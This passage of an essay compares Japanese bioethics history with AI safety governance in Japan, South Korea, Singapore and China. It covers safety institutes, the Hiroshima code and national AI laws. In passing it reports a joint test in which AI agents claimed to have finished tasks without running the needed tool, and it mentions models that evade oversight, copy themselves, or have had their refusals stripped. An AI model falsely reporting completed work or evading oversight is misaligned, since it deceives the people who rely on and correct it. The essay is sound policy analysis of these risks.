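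In November 2026 the government went further. Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that it will announce its aim to rank third, after those two countries, when it revises its main national security documents later in the year. Japan is a long way from third place. *AISIへの期待* (Saito, 2026), a talk by a Cabinet Office official, reports that private investment in AI in 2024 was $0.93 billion in Japan, $9.29 billion in China and $109.08 billion in the United States. Britain, Sweden, Canada, France and Germany each had more than twice Japan's total. Only 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 81% in China and 70% in the United States.

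These figures are two years old, and the government has since promised more than a trillion yen for AI. Still, Japan would have to overtake eleven countries in private investment to reach third place, which gives it a strong reason to avoid rules that might drive developers away. Its wish to catch up could also help J-AISI, because the government wants to protect the AI it is paying for. The institute's security work would probably benefit first, and its alignment work only if officials came to see alignment as a security problem too.

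### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan has influenced AI rules abroad more than its investment in AI would suggest. At the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, it proposed international rules for generative AI, and the G7's leaders approved them that December. The rules include guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organizations that develop the most advanced systems.

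The code lists eleven actions for developers, including looking for risks before and after releasing a system, publishing what it can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting the system from theft, and helping people recognize AI-generated content. The risks to consider include weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code, which Japan promotes abroad, is more explicit about loss of control than the definition Japan's own institute uses.

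The code was only partly Japanese in origin, and much of it closely resembles the promises that American AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Japan contributed the chairmanship, the name and a great deal of diplomacy, which got the other G7 members to adopt a common text and later drew in countries outside the G7.

The OECD began running a reporting framework in early 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, such as how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Taking part is voluntary, and nobody checks whether the answers are true. Nineteen companies had joined by 26 May 2025. J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) still gave that count in July 2026, so the present number may be higher. Early participants included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, and Japanese companies such as NEC, NTT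 and SoftBank.

It is hard to show that the code has changed what developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own safety policies before the framework existed, so their reports probably describe what they were already doing. A company without such a policy may learn more from answering the questions. The reports also make companies easier to compare, which helps customers and researchers even if no company behaves differently.

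Governments have been more eager to join. By April 2026, a Friends Group for countries and regions that support the process had 56 members. Membership requires little, so the count measures goodwill more than compliance. The clearest legal effect has been in Japan, where the AI Act provides for government guidelines in line with the Hiroshima rules.

### Whether the ethics serve industry

Some critics think Japan's talk of ethical AI is mainly a way of selling AI. The anthropologist James Wright raised this charge as a question in the title of a 2024 article, *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan: Ethics-washing Society 5.0?* Society 5.0 is the government's name for a future society built on data and AI, and "ethics-washing" means using ethical language to make a project look better than it is.

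Official documents give this suspicion some support. In its second Basic Plan, the government cites the principles for a human-centred AI society that it adopted in 2019 as a reason to "thoroughly promote innovation while mitigating risks", and calls trustworthy AI "Japan's competitive edge". J-AISI's director says in *JAI-Trust* (Murakami 2026) that the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. J-AISI's 8.8 billion yen was about 2% of the more than 400 billion that the government set aside for AI in the same economic package.

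None of this shows that the principles are insincere. Officials say openly that they want to promote industry, and a safe product is often easier to sell. A better test of sincerity is a case where safety or individual rights conflict with the industry's interests, as with personal data. In 2026 the Diet changed the privacy law so that companies can pass on personal data without the individual's consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. The Diet also set penalties for companies that break the exemption's conditions. The change favours industry but still gives privacy some protection, and it shows that Japan is willing to put penalties into a law about AI.

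J-AISI defends flexible rules by arguing that developers replace AI products every month or quarter, so governments cannot regulate them like a technology that changes from year to year. Voluntary guidance can keep up because J-AISI and the ministries can revise it whenever they learn something. The European Union's decision in November 2025 to delay its rules on high-risk AI by 16 months gives this view some support. Japan replaced its entire Basic Plan in about half a year.

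The argument is good on writing rules but weaker on getting anyone to follow them. A ministry can update a guideline regularly without knowing whether companies have read it. Flexible governance also needs someone to notice when a guideline has failed, preferably before an accident. J-AISI has that job for frontier models, but in April 2026 it could not yet test them. Until it can, officials will have to learn about dangerous models from developers, foreign institutes or the news.

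The Cabinet Office seems to accept part of this criticism. Its April 2026 slides describe a "Japanese model" in which the government and companies write safety tests together, the government can run the tests itself, and J-AISI gives technical help with any binding laws that become necessary. In the second Basic Plan, the government promised to review the AI Act but did not say whether it would consider adding penalties.

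## Objections to the comparison, and evidence from other Asian countries

Japan's ministries are issuing AI guidelines without penalties, as they once did for medical research, and Japanese AI safety groups use borrowed words, as the country's early bioethicists did. These resemblances could be misleading, because AI differs from medicine in how far its harms spread, how much of the work is engineering, how fast it changes and who controls it. Japan may also be unlike other countries.

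### Harms that cross borders

A country can choose its own criterion of death with little effect on other countries. When the Diet let people keep the traditional criterion, the burden fell mainly on Japanese patients waiting for hearts. A few of them joined waiting lists abroad, but doctors in other countries could carry on as before.

Suppose instead that a company publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, after judging it safe by its own country's standards. A user in a second country retrains it to answer questions about pathogens, and people in a third country die in the resulting outbreak. The third country had no say in the decision, and the company cannot recall the files. This scenario is plausible. Singapore AISI's 2026 consensus report puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary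 of a meeting held by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that fifteen minutes of searching turns up a copy of Google's Gemma 4 that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Morioka's pluralism on death therefore can't be extended to models like this. But bioethics also covers acts that affect other countries. Scientists who make a virus more infectious endanger people everywhere, and a child born from an edited embryo can move abroad and have children. Japan left much embryo research to guidelines, but after scientists in China implanted edited embryos, it made doing so a crime.

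Many harms from AI also stay local. If a hospital chatbot tells a dying woman her prognosis against her family's wishes, nobody abroad is worse off. Japanese and American hospitals could give their chatbots different instructions, as they have long done with their doctors.

### Engineering and values

If AI safety is mostly engineering, the disputes over bioethics may have little to do with it. Culture may affect how families feel about a brain-dead relative whose body is still warm, but it doesn't affect whether a program leaked a password.

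The best evidence for this objection is a joint study by the South Korean and Singaporean safety institutes, published in June 2026. Over six months, they tested whether AI agents leak data, using twelve scenarios and two sets of testing tools. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that agents often did their tasks well while mishandling sensitive information, and sometimes claimed to have finished without running the necessary tool. The institutes reached the same conclusion even though they work under different laws. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads the Korean institute, concluded that countries can cooperate without identical laws if they share methods and produce comparable evidence.

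The institutes planned the study together, however, so they had presumably agreed beforehand on what counted as sensitive. Singapore AISI's glossary separates two tasks that are easy to confuse. Verification asks whether a system meets its specification, and validation asks whether the specification is what people need. Japanese doctors faced a similar division over brain death:

| Subject | What specialists can measure | What measurement cannot settle |
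|---|---|---|
| Brain death | Whether the brain has stopped working for good | Whether the patient is dead |
| AI agents that handle files | Whether an agent sent a file to an outsider | Which facts are private, and from whom |
| Help with biological weapons | How much a model improves a novice's chances | How much risk to accept for the sake of useful biology |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | How hard it is to teach the model that material later | Which knowledge a model should lack |
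| Alignment | Whether a system follows its specification | Whose intentions go into the specification |

The 1985 study group chose its tests for brain death after six months' work. The argument about whether brain-dead patients were dead went on for another twelve years, and Tachibana disputed the tests as well.

Many participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of AI ethics across countries, thought that the common frameworks fail abroad because they rest on one culture's assumptions about harm, fairness and what is appropriate. Their views concern ethics frameworks and don't show that a test for data leaks would also fail abroad. The objection to the comparison therefore holds for evaluations and security work, but much less for alignment.

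Some scholars think countries can agree on rules without agreeing on values. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same decision for different reasons. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that Buddhists and Western liberals can support the same human rights even though they have very different ideas of the person. Critics reply that rules that everyone can accept may have little content, while supporters think a rule with several justifications is harder to overturn.

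Japan's 1992 commission on brain death is a useful test of this idea, because its members accepted transplants without agreeing on what death was. Their agreement was enough to produce a report, but legislators were still arguing in 1997 over rules that depended on the definition of death. Agreement on a practice can therefore settle one case without settling later ones that depend on the unresolved question.

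Other writers object to treating culture as an obstacle. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) argues that a human rights approach to AI governance needs cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) criticizes both relativists, who leave cultures with nothing to discuss, and people who only want to fit other cultures into a finished framework. It proposes that ethics should develop through friction between cultures.

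Something like this happened in Japan in 1973, when feminists responded to the disabled activists' criticism by proposing a goal that both movements could campaign for. But the two movements shared a language and opposed the same bill. An AI company and its critics abroad usually have neither a common language nor a common political fight, so somebody would have to bring them together.

### Twenty-nine years and a few weeks

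Japan passed a transplant law almost 29 years after its first heart transplant. Companies now release frontier models within weeks of one another, so a country that moved at that pace would be regulating models that nobody used any more.

AI can change too fast even for projects that last only months. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the South Korean government launched a project in June 2025 to build national models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Fourteen months later, the newspaper Money Today (2026) reported that the science ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap with the best models was still large. Developers had probably replaced some of the agents in the Korean and Singaporean institutes' six-month study by the time the results came out.

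But the 29 years reflect distrust and political deadlock more than the speed at which Japanese institutions can change. Within ten years of the first ethics committee at a medical school, every medical school had one. Telling cancer patients their diagnosis became normal in about five years, and the Diet banned human cloning less than four years after the announcement of Dolly's birth.

All of these changes were still much slower than the release of new models. Bioethics therefore offers little help with rules for particular models, but it is more relevant to rules that outlast them, such as who must test a model and who may see the results. Legislators can also revise a law quickly if they expect revisions to be necessary. South Korea enacted an AI law in January 2025 that took effect a year later, and the version published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists two acts that amended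 it in between.

### Who is able to refuse

Every country has its own licensed doctors, so Japanese surgeons could prevent heart transplants in Japan for decades by not performing them. But frontier models come mainly from a few companies in the United States and China, and a Japanese official who objects to how one of these companies trains its models cannot order it to stop.

The philosopher Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, raised a related objection to using medical ethics as a model for AI. At least 84 groups had by then published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on something close to Beauchamp and Childress's four. An expert group advising the European Commission, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt thought this agreement promised less than it seemed to, because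 AI development lacks four things that help doctors act on their principles:

- **A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. Developers, users and the people a system affects may want different things, and company employees owe their main duty to shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have revised their standards after scandals such as the Nazi experiments. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
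- **Proven methods.** Medicine has ethics committees, licensing and professional boards to turn a principle into a decision about a case.
- **Accountability.** Doctors who break the rules can face legal and professional penalties.

Mittelstadt also warned that words such as "fairness" hide disagreements that appear only when people have to apply those words. Japanese bioethics supports the warning, since doctors and patients could both endorse informed consent while disagreeing about who decides.

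But Japanese medicine had much less of what Mittelstadt describes when bioethics arrived. Some of the doctors who experimented on prisoners in China had become deans, and nobody stood trial for the Sapporo transplant. In 1995 most medical school ethics committees still regarded their decisions as advice. Japan built much of its accountability after it had adopted the principles, and sometimes only after a scandal such as the one over valsartan. This makes Japanese medicine a closer match for AI development than the medicine he had in mind. His point about aims still stands, because a company that hides a flaw in its model does so for its own benefit, whereas a doctor who hid a cancer diagnosis usually meant to help the patient.

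Recent events in South Korea show how much depends on the few countries that build frontier models. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that the presidential adviser Ha Jung-woo cited an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 and warned that such controls could return at any time. South Korea also has less access to models for testing. According to *Can't verify safety before launch?* (Money Today, 2026), five companies let a US government centre test their models before release. South Korea has no legal channel for such testing, and its institute had never tested a model before launch.

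Governments without frontier developers still control how their own hospitals, banks and schools use AI. South Korea's law also requires foreign AI companies that operate there to appoint a local representative, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Japanese bioethics is therefore a better guide to organizations that use AI than to companies that train it. This objection is the hardest to answer, because a hospital in Osaka can use AI carefully without changing what a laboratory in California builds.

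### Whether Japan is typical

Japan is only one case, and it may be an unusual one. South Korea wrote a similar transplant law and has several times as many deceased donors per person. Evidence from other countries can answer this objection, but Singapore, South Korea and China are not fully independent tests for AI safety. Their researchers attend the same meetings, and their safety institutions are only a few years old.

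### Singapore

Singapore adopted AI safety's concepts almost unchanged and became a place where others meet to discuss them. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes how the organizers started from the international scientific report and existing lists of priorities, including those from Britain's institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The starting material was therefore mostly British and American.

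The second meeting, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries, including staff of the Japanese and Korean institutes. Its report has a section on loss of control, which J-AISI's definition of AI safety does not mention. Singapore AISI also added a fourth area, societal resilience, to the original three (risk assessment, development and control). Societal resilience means preparing for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent.

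Singapore has mainly changed the reasons given for doing safety research. Singapore AISI presents much of it as an "area of mutual interest" for competitors, and compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which share information on aviation safety. It also argues that people will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. In *Strengthening global AI safety*, Singaporean officials similarly tied the consensus to the OECD's AI principles, which include inclusive growth.

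The country's testing programme is based on the same reasoning. The government's media and technology regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that works on testing AI systems. Companies that use AI are willing to have it tested but want to know which testers to trust. In December 2024 the foundation and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization from Beijing, held a closed workshop on how countries could agree on safety tests.

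The consensus covers technical research but not policy, so the participants could agree that researchers should define thresholds for unacceptable risk without agreeing on where to set them. Morioka had warned that a standard that has to satisfy everybody will give little guidance. The organizers avoided this problem by leaving the most divisive questions for later.

### South Korea

South Korea has reworked imported AI safety ideas more extensively. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, treats two kinds of system separately. "High-performance" systems, a category that resembles frontier models, have to meet safety requirements. "High-impact" systems, such as those used in medical care, hiring, loans and criminal investigations, fall under other articles that are closer to ordinary consumer and rights protection. *South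 Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the safety duties for frontier AI the first of their kind in any country's law.

The law also sets penalties and provides for companies to set up their own AI ethics committees. These committees resemble the ones Japanese medical schools created in the 1980s, and they could have the same weakness if most members work for the company whose products they review.

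The word "safety" caused trouble in South Korea as well. In the Korean-language paper *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, 유, 노 and 조, two of whom work at the Korean institute, found the concept vague and mixed up with trustworthiness, ethics and robustness. Kim told the Seoul workshop that safety, as the law uses the word, has two parts: shielding the public from the dangers of AI, and maintaining people's trust as AI spreads through society. This definition is broader than most researchers' and concerns society more than any property of a model.

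The institute's list of risks is more conventional. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* takes the list from international discussions, and the risks include models that help make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* adds that the institute also exists to make Korean companies more competitive, an aim it shares with J-AISI.

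The Korean government's AI ethics principles of August 2026 divide concerns about AI into three levels. For individuals, they mention overreliance and weakened autonomy. For society, they mention disinformation, changes in jobs and fair payment for creative work used in training. For humanity as a whole, the preface mentions the burden on resources and the environment and the effects on future generations. These last concerns are closer to Potter's original bioethics than to the fear of losing control of AI.

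South Korea's most distinctive practice is testing the models its government pays for. The institute evaluates the teams in the national project on safety as well as performance every six months. Safety is also one of seven areas, including mathematics and Korean proficiency, in a government benchmark used to choose between the teams, according to Money Today (2026). Teams therefore have a practical reason to care about safety, though a high mathematics score could make up for a low safety score if officials simply add the scores together.

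Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models, but for most of them it published only the model's name and the kinds of test. It did publish detailed results for Kakao's Kanana. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on safety than older models from Meta and Mistral. Industry observers told 이 that the institute may have hesitated to publish full results because they would show how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones. Kim has promised to publish as much as possible from now on, unless the company behind a model refuses.

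The programme's future is uncertain. Officials expect to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate frontier programme a month later (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The institute's priorities may change too. In October 2025 Kim said that safety institutes around the world were shifting their focus from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use (Yoo 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

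### China

In China, officials and researchers use rather different vocabularies. Officials speak largely about relations between states. The National University of Singapore summarizes the Chinese position as favouring governance coordinated by the United Nations and based on sovereign equality and development. These principles address who makes the rules but don't define what makes a model dangerous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who uses it may mean accidents, cyberattacks or threats to the state.

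Chinese officials have nevertheless worried about the machines themselves. The government's 2017 AI plan called for international study of "robot alienation", which seems to cover machines escaping or turning against their makers. The plan is better known abroad for a mistranslation. The Chinese text aimed for the country to become "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, but some English versions translated this as "the world's primary" centre. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that China planned to dominate the industry.

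Chinese researchers have adopted nearly all of the international vocabulary. People from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the 2026 consensus, and one of its three lead writers works for Concordia AI. At the Seoul workshop, Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua broke loss of control down into a misaligned goal, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade oversight, as a researcher in California might have. But people who travel to an English-language workshop are the most likely to use its terms, and work published only in Chinese may look different.

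Companies have borrowed too. Alibaba's Model Spec has the same name as OpenAI's published rules for its models and a similar order of authority, in which developer instructions outrank user instructions. Alibaba revises its six principles and 43 guidelines using expert reviews and public questionnaires to find where people interpret a rule differently from its writers. This method gives more weight to disagreement about values than a finished list of principles does, although Alibaba still decides what to change.

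Stephen Casper of Harvard, one of the consensus's lead writers, told the workshop that the European Union's AI Office can compel and fine companies, while Britain's institute tests models by invitation. He thinks most countries resemble Britain, but China's way of governing AI fits neither pattern.

China's influence on other countries may come mostly through its models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face reported at the same workshop that, among the 20 most-downloaded authors on the company's site, about 75% of downloads go to models developed in China. A start-up in Osaka that builds on one of these models also inherits some of the developer's decisions about what the model should refuse.
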